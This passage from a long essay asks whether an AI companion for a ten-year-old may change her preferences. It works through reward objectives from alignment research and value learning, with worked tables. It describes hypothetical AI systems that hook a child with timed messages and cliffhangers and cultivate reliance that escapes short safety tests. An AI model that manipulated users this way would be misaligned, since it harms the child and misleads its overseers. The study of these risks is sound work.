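Another reply is to keep the adult Mia as judge but discount some of her judgements. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to the few options they have. Suppose Mia at thirty says she has never cared much for company. If she stopped seeing other children at eleven because version A always had another episode ready, her remark is poor evidence that she lost nothing.

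The difficulty is that everybody's options narrow. Rosati's *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006) starts from the fact that people have limited means and only one life, and that some pursuits become impossible with age. A woman who wanted to be a gymnast at nine and is happy as a vet at forty has adapted, and there is nothing wrong with her happiness. Elster distinguished people who adjust without noticing from people who deliberately change their own desires. This distinction is sensible, but it concerns how a person came to want something rather than how many options she had.

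Discounting adaptive preferences also does not help in the case that should worry Mia's parents most, in which she loses no options. Sunstein's Mary can choose other health plans and still prefers the one she was given. A companion could likewise leave Mia free to see friends whenever she liked and change only how much she wanted to.

### Three people who come to love jazz

In the essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann proposes judging a change in someone's values by how it came about, regardless of the result. Ammann calls a change legitimate if the process behind it was acceptable, much as political philosophers ask whether a government's procedures are legitimate apart from whether its policies are wise. Ammann's reason is close to the sceptic's. When someone's values change, so does the standard for judging them, and it is unclear what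 standard anyone could use to tell whether the new values are better.

Ammann illustrates the idea with three people who don't care for jazz and end up loving it. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love the music. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system recommends a lot of videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

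Ammann sees two main differences between Daniel and Elsa: how far each directed the process, and whether each could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point, while the cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa, even if she had joined freely. Finley falls somewhere in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no inkling at the start that jazz might be worth the effort, the company's commercial interests did much to shape the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back.

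Version A resembles Finley's recommender, but it also sends messages timed to arrive during violin practice. Version B is harder to classify because Mia already liked otters but hadn't shown any wish to become a reader. Much also depends on how easily she can drop the mystery game when it bores her.

Some changes seem acceptable even though the person can't stop them halfway. Someone crossing a rope bridge may be safer if she has to keep going, and a person might be better off committed to a change until it is complete. Ammann acknowledges the appeal of this argument and admits that insisting on legitimacy means missing some good changes. It would rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out afterwards. Ammann accepts this loss because giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. Ammann is also wary of settling such cases by what a wiser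 version of the person would have wanted, since it is unclear what that version would want or whether there is only one.

Ammann also thinks it wrong to obstruct legitimate changes, so the companion can't avoid doing wrong just by keeping Mia as she is. In one of Ammann's examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it works from the values he already has, he is less likely to find anything really new to him. Ammann borrows the term "value collapse" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen for a related danger, in which people put a number on something they care about and then stop noticing what the number doesn't measure. Students who watch their grade average may lose sight of curiosity. Version B's point per page could have the same effect on Mia's reading if she starts counting pages too.

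### Choosing to become someone else

Daniel's case comes out of a debate about whether anyone can rationally choose to become a different sort of person. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if someone can't know what it is like before having it and it changes her core preferences or goals. Paul's standard example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, is becoming a parent. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't simply go by what she wants now, since the child may change it, or by what she would want as a mother, since she will only have those wants if she decides to become one.

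Sebo and Paul, in *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021), describe such changes as in a sense irreversible. A student can drop out of college, but her time there will still have affected her. Mia's ability to correct course is limited in the same way, because deleting the app at twelve would stop the process but wouldn't undo its effects over the previous two years.

Richard Pettigrew suggests that the chooser should combine the preferences of her past, present and possible future selves, taking account of how likely each future self is. Paul objects that this treats her future selves as though they were other people. Pettigrew's proposal has a further flaw as a rule for companions, because a companion affects how likely each future self is. If version A made it 95% likely that Mia would grow up devoted to companions, the devoted Mia's preferences would get most of the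 weight among her future selves. R. A. Briggs would give priority to the preferences a person actually comes to have over those she might have had. That also favours a companion that can influence which preferences she comes to have.

Agnes Callard approaches the problem through aspiration, the gradual work of coming to value something. An aspirant like Daniel acts on what she calls proleptic reasons. He has an incomplete sense that jazz is good, and he expects to understand it better if he keeps at it. Callard thinks this makes the change rational, even though he can't yet give a jazz lover's reasons.

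Aspiration helps with version B. Suppose Mia has a friend who gets so absorbed in books that she misses her bus stop, and Mia tells the companion that she wishes she could read like that. The otter novel then helps her with something she has begun. Without that wish, the same novel is part of somebody else's plan for her. The difference would not show in how much she reads or how much she enjoys it. Where the wish came from also matters, because a companion could spend a month telling her stories about enviable bookworms until she expressed it.

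### Children don't choose their upbringing

A five-year-old didn't choose her language, her school or her family's religion, and she can't leave. Adults praise some things and frown on others long before she can question their judgments. By Ammann's two criteria, her upbringing looks more like Elsa's cult than Daniel's concerts, although most families are plainly not cults. Ammann doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and says the account still needs to be tested on parenting and education.

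Clayton thinks ordinary upbringing goes wrong in something like this way. Many liberals conclude that a state shouldn't promote a religion, because citizens don't choose their state and it forces them to do things. Children don't choose their parents either, so Clayton argues that parents shouldn't enrol a child in any controversial view of life, whether by baptising her and teaching her to pray or, as committed atheists, by encouraging her to reject religion. A small child can't object to this, but as an adult she can look back and reject it. Clayton thinks parents have a weighty reason not to enrol her, because such rejection is morally troubling, they can't rule it out, and they have other adequate ways to raise her.

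This is a better use of the adult's judgement than the endorsement test. Clayton asks parents to act on reasons their daughter could accept whatever religion, career or way of life she ends up choosing, rather than to predict what she will approve of. By this standard, a companion's influence has to be acceptable to every adult Mia could have become, not only the one she does become. It could teach her to reason well, which she would need in any of those lives, but it couldn't set out to make her a violinist. Clayton would still let adults encourage an activity that the child herself is drawn to. Clayton also holds that independence requires only enough ability to think and to pursue one's goals, not as much as possible. A companion could therefore help Mia until she reads well, but her independence would give it no reason to then make her a lover of novels.

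The sceptic can still object that Mia might grow up to reject how the companion shaped her. Clayton argues in *Independence for Children* (2025) that adults owe children an upbringing from which they are not alienated later in life. But a skilful enough companion might ensure that Mia never felt alienated. The case against the companion then has to rest on Clayton's underlying ideal, that people should set their own ends. A companion that had set Mia's ends for her would violate this ideal even if she never complained.

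Hohl thinks Clayton is too strict with parents. Clayton compares shaping a child's values to operating on a comatose patient's nose without consent, but a child is awake, asks questions, argues back and takes part in forming her own views. So Hohl allows parents to influence a child's values as long as they don't try to control which values she ends up with. They may argue for veganism or Christianity if they encourage her to ask questions, tell her the truth and treat other views with respect, but they mustn't punish her for disagreeing or make her pretend to agree. Because they have so much power over her, they must also let other adults influence her, including some who don't share their views.

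These conditions make Ammann's account easier to apply to children. They require only as much self-direction as Mia has at ten, and they prevent any single influence from dominating. A five-year-old is less able to argue, so it matters more that several people help raise her and that she is learning to question them.

Hohl's distinction depends on what parents intend, and it isn't clear that a companion intends anything. The nearest equivalent is what its developers reward it for. If they reward version B when Mia becomes a keen reader, they have trained it to secure a particular outcome, which is a form of control however gentle its methods. It would count as influence only if its reward were the same whether she finished the novel or put it down.

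### What is left of the sceptical argument

An adult's approval can't show by itself that a companion served her interests. If a company surveyed 30-year-olds who had used its companion as children and found that 90% were grateful, it would have learned little, because a good companion could produce that result and so could a bad one that was very effective at winning children over. Complaints would be more informative, since the users who made them would have come to disapprove despite whatever the companion had done to win their approval.

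There can still be a standard independent of Mia's later judgment. Sleep and friends are good for her whatever she says about them as an adult. While she is still ten, her parents can also check whether she can ignore the companion, disagree with it and hear other views. But there may be no correct choice between violin and swimming for a companion to aim at, because either could lead to a good life that she would endorse. The lack of a correct answer is tolerable if the decision is mostly hers.

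The four steps also apply to Mia's parents, and the third applies more strongly to them because they have been shaping her since birth. William Galston, whom Murdoch quotes, observes that families "cannot help shaping children in specific ways". Parents who expect their children to thank them later are therefore relying on judgment that they shaped.

Parents have a stronger case than a company for shaping Mia's values, because somebody has to bring her up and nobody could do it without affecting them. A company can decline to sell a companion or sell one that does less. Adam Swift, whose view Hohl discusses, lets parents share their convictions with a child as far as their relationship needs it to flourish. A company would find it hard to claim the same need for its software. Parents are also rather bad at controlling how a child turns out. They get tired, contradict each other and lose arguments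 with their children, and they can't compare versions of themselves, as a company can with its software, to see which wins more approval. This leaves Mia room to form her own views.

Parents who cut a child off from everyone who disagrees with them leave her much less room to form different views, and the sceptical argument is as strong against them as it is against version A. A companion that answered such a child's questions honestly might be a useful outside influence, although Hohl has in mind neighbours, relatives and godparents who spend time with her.

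## Which preferences an assistant should satisfy when it can change them

To train a companion, developers need somebody to score it. If the companion changes what a child wants, they may get opposite answers depending on whether they ask the child before or after the change.

Engineers usually model a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state and the system gets a reward. The rule that sets the rewards, called the reward function, never changes. This works for chess, where checkmate is worth the same whenever it comes, but it doesn't allow for a person whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the framework but lets a person's reward function change, including as a result of the AI's actions.

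### A model of changing preferences

The model, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- the states of the world, such as whether Mia has done her homework
- the person's cognitive states, which cover anything in her that affects how she scores things, including preferences, beliefs and moods
- the actions open to the AI system
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each new state of the world and of the person after each action
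- one reward function for each cognitive state

Each reward function scores every situation, including those in which the person would feel differently. In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and gives −100 to a system that shows them to him. He gives the same score to a future in which he believes and enjoys them. If he came to believe them, he would give +100 instead, and he would want the system to persuade him again if he ever stopped believing.

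Carroll and colleagues argue that a single rule still has to score each moment from somebody's point of view, even if it treats Bob's beliefs as one more fact about the world. Using how Bob feels at the time settles the dispute between the two Bobs without an argument, and otherwise the dispute is still open.

Whether a system influenced someone depends on what it is compared with. The model uses an inactive policy, under which the system always does nothing, as the baseline. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways her preferences might develop, relative to that baseline. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best by that objective does so. Influence can be unintended. If Mia's mystery game leaves her bored by any book without a puzzle, it has influenced her even if the developers only wanted her to read more.

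A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because he could become someone who never wants the videos or someone who always wants them.

### Ten sessions with Mia

Suppose the companion has ten sessions with Mia, and in each one it either steers her or leaves her alone. She starts in the unsteered state. Steering her puts her in the steered state for the next session, and leaving her alone puts her in the unsteered state. She scores the companion's behaviour as follows.

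| | Companion steers her | Companion leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered Mia | −2 | +1 |
| Steered Mia | +3 | 0 |

The situation is normatively ambiguous because unsteered Mia would like the companion never to steer her, while steered Mia would like it always to steer her. The totals for ten sessions therefore depend on which Mia's preferences are used to score them.

| Whose preferences score the sessions | Always steer | Never steer |
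|---|---|---|
| Mia's at the time of each session | 25 | 10 |
| Mia's initial preferences | −20 | 10 |
| Mia's final preferences | 30 | 10 |

The total of 25 comes from one session at −2, when she does not yet welcome steering, and nine at +3. Under her initial preferences, all ten sessions score −2, and under her final preferences, they all score +3. If the companion never steers her, her preferences stay the same, so every method gives a total of 10.

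If outcomes are scored by the preferences she has at the time, steering her for *H* sessions scores 3*H* − 5 and leaving her alone scores *H*. Steering scores lower over two sessions (1 against 2) but higher over three (4 against 3), and each further session adds two points to its lead.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each a different way to decide whose scores count. The table shows the best policy for Mia under each objective, both when she starts unsteered and when she has been steered before the ten sessions begin.

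| Objective | How it scores a session | Mia starts unsteered | Mia starts steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her preferences at the time | Always steer | Always steer |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Always steer | Always steer |
| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Never steer | Always steer |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had by then with an inactive companion | Never steer | Steer once, then stop |
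| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at the time, which must develop as they would with an inactive companion | Never steer | Never steer |
| Myopic reward | By her preferences at the time, with no thought for later sessions | Never steer | Always steer |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the developers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
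| ParetoUD | By every preference she could come to have, each compared with an inactive companion | Never steer | Never steer |

**Real-time reward** is appealing because it judges each evening by the preferences Mia has as she lives through it. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period come close to this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A companion trained on Mia's nightly ratings would too. But nine evenings at +3 outweigh her −2 on the first evening, and the total does not show that she objected.

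Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person would rather avoid in every state. In another of the paper's examples, someone initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction either way, yet ten rounds of influence add up to 180 and ten rounds of inaction to 50, because the influenced person scores everything higher. A companion could likewise earn a high reward by making Mia rate everything more highly.

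Adding up the scores also assumes that a point from steered Mia is worth the same as a point from unsteered Mia, which is hard to defend or even to check. Unsteered Mia could score steering at −200 to show that she really minded, but steered Mia could then raise her own score in response, and the two could keep choosing more extreme scores indefinitely.

**Final reward** assumes that people judge best in hindsight. It gives a companion even more reason to steer, because the views Mia started with no longer count at all. Even a single session is enough, because by the end Mia has been steered and gives steering +3, compared with the +1 she would have given to being left alone. These numbers illustrate the circularity of relying on a child's later endorsement. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is similar in one respect, because reviewers compare replies after reading them,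 when any flattery or air of authority has already influenced them.

Under **initial reward**, the developers keep judging the companion by the scores Mia gave at the start. It then gains nothing by making her easier to please and leaves her alone, provided they asked before it had steered her. Suppose they instead collect her scores after a free trial month in which the companion has already steered her. Always steering then scores 30, and never steering scores 0. If a fortnight at her grandparents' without the companion returned her to her old self, the best policy under those scores would be to steer her again, although she would now score that at −2. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking her again every few months may not help, since a steered Mia will ask for more steering.

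Optimizing for initial reward can also push a person away from the preferences they started with. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it. By his initial scores, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it, although as a poet he scores every step at −10. Final reward does no better, because it would have the assistant keep him writing until just before the end and then let him stop, apparently because once he stops he is ambitious again and thinks well of his years of poetry. Children often announce ambitions like this, and a companion that held Mia to one she had at ten could make her miserable at twelve.

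**Natural shifts reward** is meant to avoid lock-in by scoring each session according to what Mia would have wanted by then if the companion had done nothing. If she starts out steered, the companion steers her for one more session and then stops. This works only if the companion plans all ten sessions in advance. If it replans every evening, each evening counts as the first session and she is already steered when it begins, so the companion never stops. The objective also doesn't aim to help a person become better than she would have been anyway. It fails in Derek's case too, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, and the assistant is therefore scored by that ambition.

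**Constrained real-time reward** bars the companion from changing how Mia's preferences develop. This rules out version A, the companion that steers her towards itself, but it also rules out a tutor that would get her to like fractions. As the paper points out, beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

With **myopic reward**, the companion optimizes only for the current session. It never gives up reward now to make Mia easier to please later, so it doesn't start steering her, but it continues if she has already been steered. A myopic system is also less capable because it can't plan across sessions, and it will still use tricks that raise its reward immediately.

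**Privileged reward** covers proposals to train on what a person would want if she were calm, unbiased and fully informed. If the developers choose unsteered Mia's reward function, the companion leaves her alone, and if they choose steered Mia's, it always steers. The objective is sound if they choose well, but the whole dispute about what a child's interests are is then hidden in their choice. Derek's ambition shows that even a preference that looks authentic can be a bad choice.

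**ParetoUD** is the strictest. It allows only policies that are unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that every reward function the person could come to have scores them at least as highly as inaction. From these, the system picks one that can't be improved for any of the person's possible selves without making things worse for another. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's possible selves disagree about which is better but agree that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either. A companion could likewise help Mia if she couldn't choose between violin and swimming and was doing neither.

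In the ten sessions, though, ParetoUD permits only complete inaction, because unsteered Mia scores each session of steering three points lower than being left alone. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would often recommend nothing but inaction in real life too, since inaction always passes by definition. The problem is worse with children, because a ten-year-old could still become so many different adults that almost anything a companion did would displease one of them. Clayton's standard, that an upbringing should be acceptable to whatever adult the child becomes, is less demanding in this respect. It requires only that the adult could accept the reasons for what was done, even if she would score it lower than inaction.

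Carroll and colleagues accept the criticism and say that if nothing passes, the developers might reconsider whether to build the system. That seems a fair question about a companion for ten-year-olds. Carroll and colleagues are not pessimistic overall, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes to count. An AI system might likewise learn to make acceptable trade-offs, even if none are optimal.

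### The same numbers under two names

Suppose first that the companion is version A, and that steering makes Mia attached to it. At −2, she is annoyed by messages that arrive when she is busy, but at +3 she waits for them and is disappointed by an evening without them. Most people will say that unsteered Mia should decide, and that the 25 points measure how well the companion has hooked her.

Now suppose the companion is version B and steering makes Mia love reading. Unsteered Mia, at −2, finds its talk about books dull. Steered Mia, at +3, always wants more of it, and an evening without it disappoints her. Many people will now side with steered Mia, and unsteered Mia's objection will sound to them like a child's complaint about vegetables.

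The table of scores is the same in both cases, and so is the way she moves between the two states. Any objective that uses only these will therefore favour steering by both companions or by neither. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob and a woman called Diana, who is slumped on the sofa scrolling on her phone. A digital personal trainer could nudge her into exercise. Tired Diana gives a nudge −100 and energised Diana gives it +100, just as the two Bobs score conspiracy theories. If it is right to protect Bob and right to nudge Diana, no general rule that uses only the structure of the problem can get both right. The paper is cautious about whether Diana should be nudged, since tired Diana may have every right to be left in peace, and the same goes for a ten-year-old who doesn't feel like reading a book tonight.

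Adding facts to the model's states of the world, such as how much Mia sleeps, whether she still sees her friends and how well she reads, would clearly distinguish the two versions of the companion. Developers should record such things, but they only help once somebody has decided that sleep and friends count in her favour even when she gives them a low score. That decision depends on a view about what is good for children, which has to come from outside the model.

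The two cases may also differ in whether the change lasts. People may prefer version B because they expect a love of reading to outlast the companion, whereas in the example the new preference lapses after one session without steering. A lasting change would need a different transition rule, so the two cases would differ mathematically. That difference still wouldn't distinguish the good change from the bad one, because a strong attachment to a companion might also last.

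Mia's earlier wishes matter more. If she already wished she could read like her friend, she might score the companion's efforts at +1.5 instead of −2, which is more than the +1 she gives to being left alone. She would then favour steering both before and after it happened, which would remove the ambiguity. Richard Pettigrew proposes a similar test for nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices. Because a nudge may manipulate how people later judge it, he requires that they approve of it both before and after. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of this test to policies with many steps. A companion could still pass the test by planting the wish first, unless the scoring starts before the companion has said anything.

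*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns AI trained on people whose moral judgments shift over time, also concludes that developers need to understand why a preference changed before deciding whether to follow it. If someone's preferences aren't well formed yet, the paper suggests presenting them with more cases and aligning the system with the well-formed preferences that emerge. This is sensible for an adult thinking through an unfamiliar problem, but a ten-year-old's preferences could take years to form, and the companion would help shape them during that time.

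### How far ahead the companion plans

Steering increases the companion's reward only from the third session on, so a developer might try to prevent it by shortening the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the companion plans. Researchers had disagreed about whether this helps. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two sides by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty conversations to make a child dependent, a system trained on single conversations can't learn to do it. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to raise the total reward, as it does with Mia. The paper proves a general result for cases with two possible reward functions, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average score per step after the change can be higher than the best average without it, real-time reward always creates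 an incentive to change her once the horizon is long enough. Mia's change can be undone, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover her, but the same incentive arises because her average score approaches 3 with steering and stays at 1 without it.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a longer horizon can account for drawbacks that appear later. Clickbait gets clicks but leaves users disillusioned, so only a system that ignores later effects would favor it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Bedtime cliffhangers may be similar. If Mia eventually tires of never hearing the end of a story, a companion that plans for the whole year would use fewer of them. It might also find slower methods that work better, such as becoming the only one she tells about her day.

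These effects can combine so that no simple limit is safe. In one constructed example, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards. Influence scores worse than inaction over horizons of up to 5 steps, better from 6 to 15, and worse again from 16. A developer who tested this system only at 5 and 20 steps would miss the problem.

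It may also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a company's software picks whichever reply is most likely to bring Mia back next week, without planning the replies after it. Each reply looks short-sighted, but if the company keeps deploying the software, collecting data and retraining it, each round improves its estimate of what leads to a return visit. Carroll and colleagues argue that under mild assumptions this process ends up with the same policy as explicit long-term planning. Real products may not meet those assumptions, which include accurate estimates and fairly stable user behaviour. Even then, the period over which the company measures success matters more than how many replies ahead the software plans.

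Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, finds a similar threshold for reliance, meaning how often a person does what an AI adviser says. In each round the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly worse one that makes the user rely on it more. The adviser is rewarded with the user's approval, which rises with reliance. In the worked example, the worse answer lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and, starting from no reliance, raises it by 0.01 in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before, so the adviser needs 15 later rounds to make up the loss. The policy that maximizes its reward therefore builds reliance in a relationship of 16 rounds but not in one of 15.

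The adviser's reward is the same in both cases, and only the length of the relationship differs. A companion could therefore pass a safety test of a few short chats and still behave quite differently over a school year. The model covers how much people defer to the adviser, with changes in what they want left to future work, so it doesn't show that preferences have the same kind of threshold. Wiping the adviser's memory every 15 rounds would remove the incentive, but it wouldn't undo any harm already done, and it would take away the continuity that a companion needs.

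### The inactive baseline, when someone always shapes a child

The definition of influence and three of the eight objectives compare the companion with an inactive one. Carroll and colleagues concede that inactivity is hard to define in practice. Researchers studying whether social media algorithms amplify certain posts face the same difficulty, and have compared the algorithms with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform. For Mia, an inactive companion could be one that answers questions but never suggests anything, or one she never had. A companion that stops replying would hardly count as inactive, because a child who talks to it every night would think its silence meant something.

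An adult's tastes would plausibly stay much the same if a new app did nothing to change them. But somebody is always shaping a child's tastes, so Mia's "natural" development is other people's influence, which differs from one home to the next. Without a companion, a child in one home would spend the evening playing cards with her grandfather, while a child in another would watch videos alone until midnight. A companion that behaved the same way in both homes might be a bad influence in the first and a good one in the second.

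The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict of even the strictest rule, ParetoUD. Suppose that when the companion leaves Mia alone, she opens a video app instead of having the quiet evening she scored at +1. Unsteered Mia scores the app at −3, and steered Mia scores it at 0. Ten sessions of steering now total −20 by unsteered Mia's scores, compared with −30 for inaction, and 30 by steered Mia's scores, compared with 0. ParetoUD used to forbid all steering and now calls for it in every session, although the companion hasn't changed. This holds whether the companion is steering her towards books or towards itself, so a company could justify version A by comparing it with something worse.

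Engineers who work on side effects face a version of this problem when they try to stop a robot from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes three baselines for judging such changes, none of which suits a child very well. The first is the starting state, which penalises the system for changes it didn't cause, so a companion would be penalised for Mia's growing up. The second is the state things would be in if the system had never acted. This is closer to what parents want to know, but nobody can observe the Mia who never had a companion. Engineers therefore often use a third baseline, which is what would happen if the system did nothing at this step. For Mia, that comparison starts afresh each evening from the child the companion has already changed, so small pushes could continue for a year while each one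 looks harmless compared with the companion doing nothing that evening.

The comparison with having no companion also becomes less reliable over time. Oberman notes that people's unaided abilities decline when they stop using them, so taking the adviser away doesn't return them to how they would be if they had never had one. If most of Mia's classmates have companions, her tastes without one would still partly reflect theirs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations rather than a single user, where who is connected to whom affects how well AI systems keep up with changing values.

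A further objection to treating inaction as neutral is that inaction can entrench harm. Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast an AI system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline, but they acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where a person's path already involves addiction, violence or discrimination. For a neglected child, constrained real-time reward would require the companion to leave her preferences as neglect would have made them.

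The baseline could be what a person would do in the same position, rather than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the standard in education. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in which the baseline is a system that always hands the decision back to a human. A companion built on that idea might answer Mia's question about quitting the violin by telling her to talk to her parents. This is usually a safe default, but it makes the parents' influence the baseline even in families where the parents are the problem.

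A tutor seems the most useful comparison for a child, because we expect a tutor to have some influence and can ask whether the companion has too much. If a good tutor who spent the same hours with Mia would also have made her keener on books, version B has done nothing unusual. But someone has to decide what makes a tutor good, so the standard still depends on a view about how adults should treat children. Version A also has no obvious human counterpart, since a tutor who messaged a ten-year-old at half past four to keep her from her violin practice would soon be dismissed.

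## What a child's behaviour reveals about the child's interests

A companion learns about Mia mostly from what she says and does, such as which story she picks, how long she stays and what she says she enjoyed. Value learning means inferring what a person wants, or what is good for them, from this kind of behaviour and feedback. It works best with people who know what they want and are good at getting it, but ten-year-olds often don't know what they want and aren't good at getting it.

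### From choices to values

The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function and the system learns behaviour that earns a high reward. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists and computer scientists developed these methods separately and arrived at much the same formulas. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

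People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual method assumes only that they choose better options more often. The probability that someone chooses option *a* is proportional to exp(beta × *Q*(*a*)), where *Q*(*a*) is the option's value to that person, including its later consequences, and beta measures how reliably they pick the better option. They choose at random when beta is 0 and almost always choose the best option when beta is very high. With two options, the difference in value is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their choice frequencies, divided by beta.

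Suppose Mia can have a cartoon or a book each evening and picks the cartoon 73% of the time. The ratio of 73 to 27 is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1. What this means for Mia depends on what the developers assume about her.

| Assumption about Mia | What her choices then imply | Predicted cartoon choices |
|---|---|---|
| Beta is 1 | The cartoon is worth 1 unit more to her | 73% |
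| Beta is 2 | The cartoon is worth half a unit more to her | 73% |
| Beta is 1, and immediate fun adds 2 units to the cartoon's appeal when she chooses | The book is worth 1 unit more to her | 73% |

Ten thousand more evenings at 73% would not help distinguish between the rows. Changing beta changes the size of the gap between the cartoon and the book, but the cartoon stays ahead. The size of the gap still matters if the companion has to compare a cartoon with, say, half an hour of sleep. Allowing for immediate fun matters more because it reverses the order, which would give a companion meant to serve Mia a reason to suggest the book.

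In economists' usual models, as Rawat and Rust explain, Mia also picks the best option on the other 27% of evenings, but she knows things the observer doesn't. Perhaps she chooses the book when she has already seen the episode. This explanation gives the same formula for her choices as assuming that she sometimes makes mistakes, so the formula can't show which explanation is right.

### Any behaviour fits any set of values

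In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this difficulty is general. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is almost trivial, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

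Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever an assistant does, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible under any policy and any reward function. Without assumptions about how rational the person is, her behaviour can't rule that reward function out.

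Scientists faced with too many explanations usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. Three very simple explanations would fit everything Mia does:

- She wants nothing at all and acts out of fixed habit.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and is perfectly bad at getting it.

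Each of these explanations takes hardly more words to state than the behaviour itself. Her mother's explanation is that Mia likes stories but is tired by evening and takes whatever is easiest. It is longer because it has to specify how tired she is, how easy each choice is and on which evenings. The claim that sensible explanations are always more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence from psychology. But even without that conjecture, anyone can take the mother's explanation, reverse both Mia's wants and the way she pursues them, and get another explanation that is about as simple and fits equally well.

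Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people plausibly want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People make them all the time. For example, when a child drops an ice cream and bursts into tears, people assume she didn't mean to drop it.

The assumptions matter even more when the system that observes the choices also influences them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. Version A of Mia's companion could lead its developers to the same error. If they count every further episode as a free choice, they will mistake the effect of the cliffhangers for a love of long chats. They couldn't detect this mistake from the log of her choices, so they would have to decide beforehand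 that a choice made in the middle of a cliffhanger is weaker evidence.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few modest assumptions would let developers learn the rest from data. One such assumption could be that people choose more sensibly in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but some take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

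Asking Mia on Saturday what she would like to do on Sunday could therefore help separate the two explanations. If she likes cartoons more, she should still choose the cartoon 73% of the time. If immediate fun was adding 2 units in the cartoon's favour, and has no effect a day ahead, she should choose the book 73% of the time. But treating the Saturday answer as the better guide is a normative assumption, and Mia may say "book" only because she has learned that it pleases adults.

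*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds this kind of inconsistency into its method for inferring preferences. Its example of a naive planner is Alice, who walks past a doughnut shop without foreseeing that she will want to stop once she is close. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and may take a longer route to avoid it, which reveals a lot about the planner's preferences. Similarly, if Mia asked her mother to keep the tablet downstairs at night, her request would be better evidence of how much she values sleep than two weeks of late evenings.

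A developer who doesn't know which biases a person has could try to learn them from data. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people who moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident and some easily tempted, and many chose with some randomness. A program had to infer what each person wanted from their behaviour. Every version of the program was built on the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version was also given what the person wanted in some of the tasks, and another used the added assumption that people are close to rational. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the possible reward a planner would collect by pursuing what the program had inferred.

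| What the program assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| People follow the formula with beta | 79.7% |
| Biases learned from tasks with known wants | 89.5% |
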